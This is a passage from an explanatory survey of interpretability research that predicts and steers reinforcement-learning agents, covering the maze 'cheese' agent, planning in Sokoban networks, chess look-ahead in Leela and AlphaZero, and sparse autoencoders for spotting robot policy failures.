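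The effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is also odd, because only the number of steps affects the discounted reward. Mini and colleagues concluded that seeing the cheese nearby makes the mouse more likely to pursue it, however long the path. The evidence for this is weaker. The straight-line distance and the number of steps are strongly correlated (0.886), so their effects are hard to separate. When the researchers repeated the regression on 13 of the maze networks, including this one, the corner distance and the number of steps had negative weights in all of them. The weight of the straight-line distance was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one.

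Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the agent samples its actions, so the same maze can end differently on another run. If the mouse has an 80% chance of reaching the cheese in a maze, a forecaster who knows this will still mispredict about one run in five. The data include only one run per maze, so they do not show how much of the 17.6% error rate is due to chance.

### Swapping activations between mazes

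The researchers found the 11 cheese-tracking channels halfway through the network by moving the cheese around the maze and looking for patches of positive activations that moved with it. The clearest example was channel 55, whose activations are normally around 0.6 at the cheese and slightly negative elsewhere.

To test whether these channels affect behaviour only by carrying the cheese's position, Mini and colleagues used resampling. It works as follows:

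1. Run the network on maze A and note the most probable action at the decision square.
2. Run it on maze B, which has different walls, and store the activations of the 11 channels.
3. Run it on maze A again, but replace the 11 channels with the stored values from maze B before the later layers use them.
4. Check whether the most probable action has changed.

If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the positions differ, the network should act as if the cheese were at its maze B position. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action changed in 40% of cases when the positions differed and in 11% when they were the same.

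The remaining 60% of cases are not all failures, because the false position may lie in the same direction as the real one, or the mouse may have been ignoring the cheese anyway. The 11% is harder to dismiss, because it means that the channels also carry something besides the cheese's position.

A second measurement gave a less clear result. For 30 mazes, the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every square and compared the 11 channels with 11 others picked at random.

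| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese changes the effect only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected, but about 70% of their effect remains when the cheese stays where it was. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence on the cheese's location is weaker than their hypothesis implies. They suggest that they may have picked channels with a large influence on actions generally, and that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones. The decision-square result supports the second explanation, but even if both are right, there is still evidence that the channels do more than encode the cheese's location.

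### Moving the mouse with one activation

To attract the mouse, the researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times the channel's usual value at the cheese.

To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese, targeted every open square in turn, and calculated how likely the edited policy was to take the direct route there. Long routes have low probabilities simply because they have more steps, so the researchers took the geometric mean. For a route of $t$ steps with actions $a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}$, the normalised path probability is

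$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

If the policy gives every correct step a probability of 0.9, the measure is 0.9 whether the route has 5 steps or 50. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0.

On a ten-step route, a measure of 0.647 means the mouse would walk straight to the target only 1.3% of the time, and a measure of 0.695 means 2.6%. The mouse might reach the target more often by routes that include a few wrong steps, which the measure doesn't count. The averages also combine very different results for different targets. With edits to seven of the channels, the measure was about 0.9 for squares on the usual route to the top-right corner but below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from it.

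Like the unedited mouse, the edited one tends to ignore cheese far from the corner. The edit changes where the cheese appears to be, but not how the network weighs it against the corner.

### Adding and subtracting whole patterns

The difference in activations between a maze with and without cheese is an example of a steering vector, which researchers add to or subtract from a network's activations without having to find the right channels. The team computed this "cheese vector" with the mouse at its starting square:

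$$v = A(\text{with cheese}) - A(\text{without cheese}), \qquad A' = A + \alpha v$$

Here $A$ stands for all 32,768 activations at the halfway layer. At the starting square, setting $\alpha = -1$ gives the activations without cheese by definition. The researchers kept subtracting the same vector as the mouse moved, although the result then no longer exactly matched the activations without cheese. At the decision squares of 100 mazes, the median probability of stepping toward the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Using random numbers of a similar size instead made the mouse's movements incoherent.

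Subtracting the vector seems to hide cheese at a particular place. In some mazes, this produced almost the same behaviour as removing the cheese, although in at least one it did not. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This interpretation would explain why adding the vector does nothing, since the network already detects the cheese.

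Alex Turner, who supervised the project, later looked for a vector that would attract the mouse to the top-right corner. A colleague had noticed that the mouse is more drawn to the top right when a corridor reaches the corner of the grid. Turner therefore took a maze, opened such a corridor, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this "top-right vector" made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, often in other mazes too. It also worked when combined with subtracting the cheese vector. Subtracting the top-right vector had almost no effect, which Turner could not explain. Applying the vector at 20 times its normal strength broke the mouse's policy.

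A top-right vector taken from a 3 by 3 maze sent the mouse to the middle when added in a much larger maze. The game places small mazes in the centre of the grid and surrounds them with walls, so the top-right corner of a 3 by 3 maze is near the middle of the screen. The vector may therefore represent an open corridor at a particular place on the screen rather than a general desire to go to the top right. If so, subtracting it in a maze without that corridor would remove little, just as adding the cheese vector adds little.

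### The forecasts

Turner's team wrote down forecasts during the project to guard against hindsight bias, and two of them have a stated probability and a clear outcome. Turner gave a 30% chance that his first attempt at a top-right vector would work, and it did. He also gave an 80% chance that the cheese vector would visibly work on at least 7 of the other 14 maze networks, whose results he had deliberately not looked at. It worked on 13, though the result was ambiguous for one of these, the network trained on a 2 by 2 region, because that mouse rarely goes for cheese. The 14th network was trained with the cheese always in one square and ignores cheese.

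The Brier score is a common way to score such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect score is 0. These two forecasts score 0.49 and 0.04, an average of 0.265, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%. Both forecasts were too pessimistic, but two are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

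The team had also suspected that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after accounting for the number of steps. This suspicion came from shard theory, the idea that training gives an agent several separate tendencies, or "shards", which different situations activate. The regression on the main network supported it, with the reservations above. Turner had a hunch that the edit to channel 55, the most striking result, would work, but did not record a probability before trying it.

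Before publishing the results, Turner invited outsiders to make forecasts too. *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, which he posted as TurnTrout, asked, for example, how likely it was that the team could send the mouse to a range of destinations in at least 75% of mazes by editing at most 0.01% of activations, which is three activations at the halfway layer. One respondent answered 15% and another 35%. Turner later guessed, without calculating the figures, that editing about 11 activations would send the mouse to the top left of the largest mazes half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. His guess is not enough to settle the question as he had worded it.

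The outsiders did better at predicting behaviour. Both expected the mouse to go to nearby cheese and otherwise head for the top-right corner, which is roughly what happens. Neither mentioned the distance between the cheese and the corner, the strongest of the three predictors. One of them had heard a little about the results, so their success is weak evidence of what people can predict from the training setup alone.

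Mini and colleagues promised to publish their own answers later, though they did not have answers to every question on the list. They had included some questions only to avoid giving away what they had found. In the discussion of the published results, Turner wrote that he had not yet worked out how much shard theory had helped, and that he would need to go back to the recorded predictions to do so.

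### From the cheese to a direction

The halfway layer shows where the cheese is, but the network has to output a direction. In a follow-up, another researcher examined the network's last layer of filters, just before it combines their outputs into action scores. They compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, which changed the first step toward the cheese from right to up. Channel 121 had a high total activation when the path led up and a low one otherwise, and channel 73 did the same for right.

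When the cheese was in its training region, these signals pointed to it. The researcher examined decision squares in large mazes where channel 73 was strongly active, and the mouse went right at 98% of them, always toward the cheese. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went right in 98% of such cases, but the cheese lay that way in only 33% and the corner in 65%. The last steps of the computation therefore worked as they had in training, but the signal they received often pointed to the wrong destination.

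The researcher also disabled channel 121 in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This confirms that the channel pushes the mouse upward. It does not show that the channel is specifically responsible for seeking the top-right corner, because a mouse that starts at the bottom left and is less inclined to go up will reach the bottom right more often whatever its goal.

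These channels predict the mouse's next step very well, but only because they are so close to the output. Reading them is much like running the network and looking at its action probabilities. The 98% also can't be compared with the 82.4% from the regression, because it covers one step rather than a whole run and includes only cases selected for strong activity in the channel.

The network has located the cheese by halfway through, and it has often settled on a direction by the last layer of filters. It must weigh the cheese against the corner somewhere between these layers, but neither study worked out how.

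Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, re-examined the maze agent using saliency maps and pictures of its activations. In the first layer, they found channels that respond to walls, paths and corners, but none that respond specifically to the mouse or the cheese. The mouse and the cheese stood out only when they grouped positions by their values across all 64 channels. Information can therefore be present in a combination of channels even when it isn't visible in any single channel. This is a reason to be cautious about the 11 channels, which Mini and colleagues also found by looking at channels one at a time.

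Trim and Grayston also tested whether the mouse uses the corner as a stepping stone, going there first and then on to the cheese. In one maze, a saliency map highlighted the cheese while the mouse moved away from it toward the corner, which fits this idea. They then placed the mouse in the corner, with a straight path to the cheese on its left. It moved down with a probability of about 51% and left with a probability below 10%, which counts against the stepping-stone explanation, at least in this maze. Most of their conclusions rest on single mazes, so they are better treated as hypotheses to test on more mazes than as findings about the agent in general.

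### A goal or a belief?

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representing one of the agent's goals. A reader of their first write-up asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation, when it could instead encode a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the real cheese changes the channel, as would be expected if it encoded such a belief.

Turner replied that any motivation must consist of parts that do not look like motivations on their own. He considered "cheese-seeking motivation" shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a location that changes with the cheese's position. On this view, an edit that changes where the cheese appears to be counts as changing the motivation. Another team member argued that different cheese-tracking channels seem to start slightly different computations, which encourage the mouse to pursue cheese under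 different conditions. Channel 42, for instance, seemed to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

The reader accepted that motivation reduces to simpler parts, but objected that editing beliefs would not control a more capable agent, because an agent with complicated plans might respond unexpectedly to a false belief. Turner agreed, and said he was mainly interested in how training forms motivations, not in this kind of control.

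The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what a forecaster can learn from channel 55. Reading the channel would show where the mouse was going if it encoded the mouse's current goal, but shows only that the network has detected the cheese if it encodes a belief.

Most of the evidence suggests a belief about where the cheese is rather than a desire for it. The channel marked the cheese wherever the researchers put it, including places that the mouse tends to ignore. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector did not make the mouse keener to reach the cheese, which counts against the first idea Turner's team had, that the vector might represent a general desire for cheese.

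A simple test on the existing agent could show whether a channel represents the mouse's current goal or the cheese's position. The test would compare mazes that have the cheese in the same place, where the mouse goes to the cheese in some and to the corner in others. A channel for the current goal should be weaker when the mouse goes to the corner, while a channel for the cheese's position should look the same in both cases.

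A stronger test would need a new agent, because this one uses the cheese's position for only one purpose. Suppose cheese earns a reward in mazes with grey walls but a penalty in mazes with red walls, where the mouse has to reach a gem instead. The researchers would then insert a false cheese signal into the channel in a red maze. If the channel encodes a belief, the mouse should avoid the marked place, and if it encodes a goal, the mouse should go there. The mazes would need loops so that the mouse could avoid the marked place and still reach the gem.

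### Did the internals improve on the baseline?

Mini and colleagues used the internals to predict how edited networks would behave, with real success. They could not have learned which of 32,768 activations to change from records of where the mouse went. They did not use the activations to predict what the unedited mouse would do, so their internal findings did not improve on 82.4%.

The internals only partly explain the baseline. They show how the cheese's position reaches the policy, which is why distances to the cheese can matter. They don't explain why cheese near the corner attracts the mouse more, even though the regression depends most on the distance between the cheese and the corner. The resampling experiments reproduced this preference when the false cheese was near the corner or far from it, but the cause lies in later layers.

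A researcher could easily test whether the activations improve the predictions by adding them to the regression alongside the distances. The added input could be the peak value of channel 55 or the activations of all 11 channels at the start of each run. If accuracy on new mazes rose clearly above the 84.1% achieved with six distances, the activations would contain predictive information that the distances lack. Running the agent many times in each maze would show how far accuracy could rise, given the randomness in its behaviour.

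Even a better score would not help someone who had seen the agent only in its training mazes, because the researchers identified the channels by moving the cheese out of its usual region. To predict the mouse's choice before anyone moves the cheese, that person would have to discover that the cheese and the corner compete to influence where the mouse goes, using only mazes where both lie in the same direction.

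## Internal plans in agents that play Sokoban, forage and play chess

Nobody has managed to explain how the maze network chooses its moves. But if an agent plans several moves ahead and stores the plan, a researcher could read the upcoming moves without understanding how the agent chose them. The best-studied agent of this kind plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The character can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner without a target is stuck there and the level can't be solved.

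### A network that does better when it waits

The agent is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), introduced by Guez and colleagues in 2019. It is a recurrent network, so it carries activations over from one step to the next. These activations are laid out like the board. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel has one activation per square. The network runs through all three layers three times before each action, and each run is called a tick. A layer updates a square mainly from the 3 by 3 patch around it, so information travels across the board about one square at a time.

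The agent is trained model-free, which means it has no simulator in which to try out moves. It receives a reward of 1 for each box on a target and 10 for finishing, and a penalty of 0.1 at every step. It still behaves as if it planned. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained such an agent and found that its success rate rose by 4.7% when they made it stand still for the first six steps. The board doesn't change while the agent waits, so the gain must come from further computation on the same information. That computation could be planning, but the behaviour alone does not show that it is.

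### Reading the plan off each square

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan directly. They guessed that an agent whose memory is laid out like the board would plan square by square, so they defined two quantities for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. To label a frame, they let the agent finish the episode and recorded what it did.

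They then trained linear probes to recover these labels. If $g$ stands for the 32 activations of one layer at one square, the probe gives each value $k$ a score

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

and picks the highest. With five values, that makes only 160 weights, too few for the probe to work out a Sokoban solution by itself. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels of the same collection.

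Accuracy would overstate how good a probe is here, because the agent never touches most squares again. If 90% of the labels are "never", a probe that always predicts "never" is right 90% of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. They averaged it over the five values, which gives that probe a score of about 0.19 out of 1. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the board itself instead of the activations. The probes on activations did far better at every layer. Adding the neighbouring squares to their input hardly helped, although it helped the baseline considerably, so the network seems to store the plan for a square in the activations at that square.

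Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar probes on levels that weaker versions of the agent had failed to solve. Leaving out the first five steps of each episode, they obtained F1 scores of 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for the agent's own directions. The box probe correctly predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. These levels are hard, but they have the same board size, number of boxes and rules as the training levels.

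Bush and colleagues drew the probe's predictions as arrows on the board, which showed plans forming. Chains of arrows grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at once, until they met. Sometimes a chain ran through a corridor that the agent could not use, and a few ticks later the network replaced it with a longer route. When they made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the probe's F1 scores rose over those ticks.

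The clearest link between a plan and a coming mistake comes from levels designed as traps. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor had length 2, but needed three steps of waiting to do so when it had length 14. In five examples with the longer corridor, the arrows after the first three ticks showed the agent stepping into the box and sealing the corridor, which is what it does if allowed to act at once. Someone reading the arrows could therefore have predicted the failure before the first move. With more time, the chain of arrows grew back from the far end to the entrance, and the plan changed.

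### Writing in a different plan

To test whether the network uses what the probes read, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's own weights to the activations at chosen squares:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

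| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes show how often a disturbance on the short route is enough by itself to send the agent the other way. Their results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points between probes, so the gap between the two success rates matters more than either rate alone. Leaving out the "never" vectors lowered the success rate, much more for the agent's route than for the box's. After four steps, the decoded plan in the examples had changed to the long route even on squares that the researchers had not edited, so the edits did more than force a single step.

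The same technique could improve the agent's play. In another 200 corridor levels, the agent solved none when it acted immediately. Adding the part of the plan it had not yet worked out, such as stepping into the corridor, let it solve levels it otherwise needed extra time for.

These levels were handmade and fairly easy. Taufeeque and colleagues tried edits on about 24,000 cases from the harder levels, where adding a fixed vector was not precise enough. They instead changed the activations $h$ by the smallest amount that raised the probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

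$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

Here $p$ holds the probe's weights for the new direction. If the score is already high enough, nothing changes. The box probe redirected the box as intended in 49.3% of cases, and the agent probe redirected the agent in 7.1%. Many edits failed because the new direction would have jammed the box against a wall, and the network did not follow it. When the researchers counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked, the figures rose to 82.5% and 20.7%. Once they stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

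Bush and colleagues noticed that the decoded plans contain more errors about where the agent walks than about where the boxes go, so a forecaster can trust the box arrows more than the agent's own arrows. They think the network plans the pushes first and fills in the walking afterwards.

### When the plan is not ready

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which reduces its reward by 0.1 per step and leaves the board unchanged. The reason can't be read from a reward curve. Taufeeque and colleagues collected 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels and found that most began in the first five steps. On the hard levels, the decoded plan had an F1 score of 51% at the start of cycles and 68% at the same point in other episodes. During cycles the plan also grew faster, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37.

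The agent seems to move in cycles early in a level to give itself more time to plan. Making it stand still for the first six steps removed about 75% of these cycles. When a cycle was replaced with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed the path it would have taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. Here the internals help to explain why the agent does something odd, as well as what it will do. However, forecasts are limited because the plan is least accurate while the agent is still working it out. A forecaster can reduce this problem by feeding the network the same frame several times before reading the plan, though the agent may then act differently than it would without the extra time.

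### The circuit that builds the plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) stopped using probes and instead inspected all 96 channels of the agent's memory. They found that many channels hold one piece of the plan each. A high activation in a "box right" channel at some square means that the agent will push a box right from there. The researchers called 59 of the channels path channels: 20 represent box moves, 10 represent the agent's moves and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight mark objects such as targets, eight hold the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

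To test the labels, they erased the state that a group of channels carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute those channels from the current frame. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, and doing it to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Part of that difference arises because there are more path channels, but erasing the state of a random 37 of them still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

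Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% using the earlier probe. For the agent channels, the success rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the channels for the next action worked 99.7% of the time, but these channels are of little use for forecasting, for the same reason as the last-layer channels in the maze network.

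Because single channels carry the plan, the group could read the weights between them and work out how it forms:

1. Filters that respond to the colours of boxes, targets and the agent switch on path channels at the squares beside them.
2. Other filters copy an activation to the next square in the channel's direction, extending a path forward from a box. Mirror-image filters extend paths backward from targets. Weaker ones let a path turn a corner.
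3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The filters that extend a path carry these back along it too, so the network erases the last few squares and an alternative can take over.
4. Channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so the strongest one wins.

The negative activations can cause a plan to weaken. In transitions from 512 levels, the researchers found squares where a plan had suddenly weakened beside a negative activation. Making that activation positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves, and in 48.9% for channels that hold roughly the next ten moves.

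Four more agents, trained separately from different random weights, had similar path channels and extension filters. But the account doesn't explain when the agent leaves one box to work on another, and moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can switch the network to a different plan for no apparent reason. Someone predicting the agent's behaviour from the circuit, without running the network on the new level, would get such cases wrong.

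### Levels outside the training range

Bush and colleagues tested their probes on levels that could not have appeared in training. When they removed the agent from the board, the network still planned routes from boxes to targets, though in some cases it later dropped the plan. It also formed plans for five or six boxes. When a wall appeared mid-episode and blocked the planned route, the network found another. When a wall vanished and opened a shortcut, the network changed its plan in three of the five examples and kept the longer route in the other two. These are selected examples without success rates, so they show that the probes can give sensible readings on such boards, but not how often they do.

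Taufeeque and colleagues tested larger boards more thoroughly. The DRC's output layers accept only the board size used in training, so the team replaced them with a small readout of the next action, which agreed with the original on 77.9% of medium-difficulty test data. With this readout, the agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 by 10 in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 that fitted the old size. Since it also failed more than half of the levels that fitted the old size, some failures on large boards have nothing to do with size.

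They also built simple zigzag levels with one long winding route. The agent solved these up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upward, however long it waited. This limit was observed in the agent's behaviour, and in 2024 nobody could explain it. Later analysis of the path channels explained it. On large boards the activations fade as the path grows, and on one 40 by 40 level the plan could not reach beyond 10 to 15 squares. Training on small boards had made the extension filters only strong enough for short paths. If each copy kept 90% of the strength of the last, 35% would remain after 10 squares and only 4% after 30.

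If that is the cause, stronger filters should help. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the recurrent weights by 1.2, the agent solved zigzags up to 25 by 25 and a 40 by 40 version of a level it had previously solved only at 20 by 20. With a factor of 1.4, the plan for one 40 by 40 level got stuck in a loop and the activations became chaotic.

Of the Sokoban results, this one comes closest to a forecast for unseen cases. The explanation came after the failure at 16, so it did not predict it. But it implies that other levels with long paths should also cause trouble, and it led to a repair that worked. Both were possible because the explanation is based on the weights, which are the same for every board, whereas a probe depends on the frames used to fit it.

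### What the agent will do, and why

The training reward subtracts 0.1 per step, which favours short routes, but the circuit suggests that the agent takes whichever route connects first rather than comparing their lengths. Paths grow by a few squares per tick, so the shorter one normally connects first, and it then suppresses its rival. If the circuit works this way, a long path with a head start should win.

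Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares. They wrote both routes into the network's memory, each with two squares missing, and the network chose the longer one. When they left out three squares from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter one. The prediction came from the network's internals and contradicts what the reward would suggest. But the test covered only one level and used a memory state that the agent would be unlikely to reach by itself.

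The researchers go further and call the agent a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. They think the path activations work partly like a value function because they determine which of the competing routes the agent takes. In 2024 the group looked for a stored value for each plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the agent does not compare plans by predicted value. The new evidence shows competition between routes, but whether that counts as search depends on how much evaluation the definition requires.

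Calling the network a mesa-optimiser also doesn't establish what its goal is. In training, the coloured squares that attract paths are always the places where boxes earn reward, just as the coin in CoinRun always lay beside the end wall. A decoded plan shows the route to a target but not whether the network would plan toward any square of that colour. There is some reason to expect that it would, because the filters that start backward paths respond to colour. A tester could check by adding squares of the target colour where boxes earn no reward.

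### Reading the agent or running a copy

There is a simpler way to find out what an agent will do in a new level: run a copy of it in a simulator. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared this with reading the agent's inner state. They trained four agents on Sokoban:

- MuZero learns a model of the game and searches through it with a fixed algorithm before each move.
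- Thinker also learns a model but learns for itself how to use it.
- DRC has no such model, though it seems to plan.
- IMPALA, here a network without memory, has no model and shows no sign of planning.

For each agent, a separate network learned to make two forecasts. One was the next five actions, which counted as correct only if all five were right. That is a strict standard, because a forecaster who gets each action right 90% of the time, independently, gets all five right only 59% of the time. The other was whether the agent would stand on a particular square, painted blue, within five steps:

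$$P\left(\bigcup_{k=1}^{5} g(S_{t+k}, A_{t+k}) = 1 \,\middle|\, S_t, A_t\right)$$

where $g$ equals 1 when the agent is on the blue square. The blue paint had no effect on the game. The baseline forecaster saw only the current board and action. The inner-state forecaster also saw the agent's computations: the most visited line of play for MuZero, all the imagined lines for Thinker, the memory for DRC and the last convolutional layer for IMPALA. The forecasters learned from up to 50,000 steps of play and faced 10,000 others.

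With 50,000 training steps, access to MuZero's plan raised the accuracy of action forecasts from 40% to 87%. Thinker's plans helped about as much, and the gain was moderate for DRC and IMPALA. Forecasts about the blue square did not improve, probably because the square earned no reward and the agents had no reason to represent it.

The result for DRC is hard to compare with the probe scores of Bush and colleagues, which look stronger. Chung and colleagues gave the agent's whole memory to a general-purpose forecaster, trained their agent for a tenth as many steps, and had the forecaster predict an exact sequence instead of a direction at each square. Predictions for IMPALA improved too, so some of the improvement may come from activations that summarize the board conveniently without encoding a plan.

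The simulation method used a learned model of the game, trained alongside the agent. The researchers ran DRC and IMPALA inside this model for five steps and gave the result to the forecaster. When the model was accurate, these forecasts beat every forecast based on an agent's inner state on both tasks, including those for MuZero and Thinker. The researchers did not simulate MuZero and Thinker, the two explicit planners. A simulated copy of either agent would have to plan inside the simulation, so the model would need to stay accurate over twice as many steps.

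They then made the simulator inaccurate in three ways. In the first setting, its model was much smaller and let boxes pass through walls. In the second, the game ignored the agent's action 25% of the time, which the model could not anticipate. In the third, the screen showed the character up to one square away from its true position. Accuracy in predicting the next five actions generally fell less for forecasts based on the plans of MuZero and Thinker than for those based on simulations of DRC and IMPALA. A plan can still predict actions when the model is poor because the agent only has to rank its options, while a simulated agent that receives a garbled frame may do something it would never do in the real game. For predictions about the blue square, neither method was consistently better.

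This part of the experiment compares different methods on different agents, so it does not show that reading DRC's memory would beat simulating DRC in a bad model. The researchers also repeated the training in each altered setting, so the forecasters had practised with the conditions they met. None of the tests covers a situation for which both the agent and the simulator are unprepared.

Sokoban's rules are known, so if an agent always takes its most probable action, anyone can predict exactly what it will do by running it in the game, without probes. Decoded plans become useful when the agent's next surroundings are hard to simulate, as with a robot on a street, or when someone needs the forecast before events unfold, because reading a plan requires only the current frame.

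### Where a foraging agent is heading

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler et al., 2025) studies agents that see only their immediate surroundings, whereas a Sokoban agent sees the whole board. In its environment, ForageWorld, an agent has to avoid predators while finding food in scattered patches that run out, so it benefits from remembering where it has been. The researchers recorded movement and network activity together, somewhat as neuroscientists do with animals. They could decode the agent's past and future positions from the network's recurrent state. They interpret this as planning-like behaviour in a network that has no explicit map or model of the world.

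A future position is easier to decode than a future push in Sokoban, because an animal or agent that walks steadily in one direction will soon be further along the same line. The decoder should therefore be compared with a forecast from the agent's present position and recent path. The decoding also took place in the agents' training environment, so it doesn't show that the same readout would work if food or predators behaved differently. We also can't tell from a destination alone whether the agent is going there for food, for safety or out of habit.

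### Concepts and look-ahead in chess

Researchers studying chess programs first looked for concepts rather than plans. AlphaZero, like KataGo, learned by self-play and combines a network with a tree search. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes to recover human chess concepts, such as the balance of material, from different layers and stages of training. Many concepts became recoverable as the program improved. However, the study used ordinary positions from human games, and knowing that a network represents material is not enough to predict its next move.

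Schut and colleagues came closer to predicting behaviour in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that separate the lines its search selects from those it rejects, and kept the ones that were new relative to human play and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then studied positions illustrating these concepts, and afterwards found AlphaZero's move more often in similar positions. This is encouraging for forecasting, but with only four players, it is hard to separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice.

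Leela Chess Zero, a freely available program modelled on AlphaZero, offers a closer parallel to Sokoban. Its network can choose a move without tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network looks ahead by itself. They used difficult puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not, and swapped in activations from slightly altered positions, much as in the maze experiments. The swaps especially harmed the network's play when made at the square Leela's side would move to two turns later. A probe also predicted that later move with 92% accuracy.

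The 92% figure applies to positions in which Leela finds a single best line. Another strong chess program would usually find the same move in those positions, so a forecaster could do well without examining Leela's internals. The evidence that the later move influences the present one is more important, because it partly explains Leela's choice. Leela plays the first move because of what that move makes possible. Bush and colleagues point out that the study does not investigate whether Leela can plan more generally.

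Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, extends this finding, reporting that Leela's network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, but that this depends heavily on the position. Sandmann and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, read off the move that Leela would choose at each layer. The ranking of moves kept changing until late in the network, and later layers sometimes overrode a correct solution that a middle layer had found. In those cases, a forecaster who read only the middle layers would predict a better move than the one Leela plays. All of this work covers puzzles and ordinary chess positions. It doesn't establish whether the look-ahead holds up in positions that an opponent has constructed to mislead the network, like the rings that defeated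 KataGo.

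## Sparse features as a guide to failures in new episodes

A researcher who trains a probe has to decide beforehand what it should look for. Bush and colleagues found plans in the Sokoban agent because they had guessed how the network would store them. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of features from recorded activations, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to. The method became popular for studying language models, and researchers have since applied it to agents, in one case to warn when a robot starts to fail.

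### Why a single activation is hard to name

A network often keeps track of more things than a layer has activations, so several things have to share the same activations. This is called superposition. Suppose a layer has only two activations and has to represent coins, saws and walls. It can give each object its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{coin} = (1,\ 0), \qquad \text{saw} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad \text{wall} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

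If only one object is in view, the two activations together identify it, but the first alone may not, because a value of -0.5 could mean either a saw or a wall. If several objects are in view, even both activations can be ambiguous. A saw and a wall add up to (-1, 0), and so do one coin, two saws and two walls. To work out which objects are in view, one has to assume that few are present at once.

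A sparse autoencoder builds in this assumption. In the version that Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, use, an encoder turns the activations $x$ into one number per feature, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from those numbers:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\ W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \gamma_i f_i(x)$$

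Here $u_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $\gamma_i$ is a learned scale. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i$$

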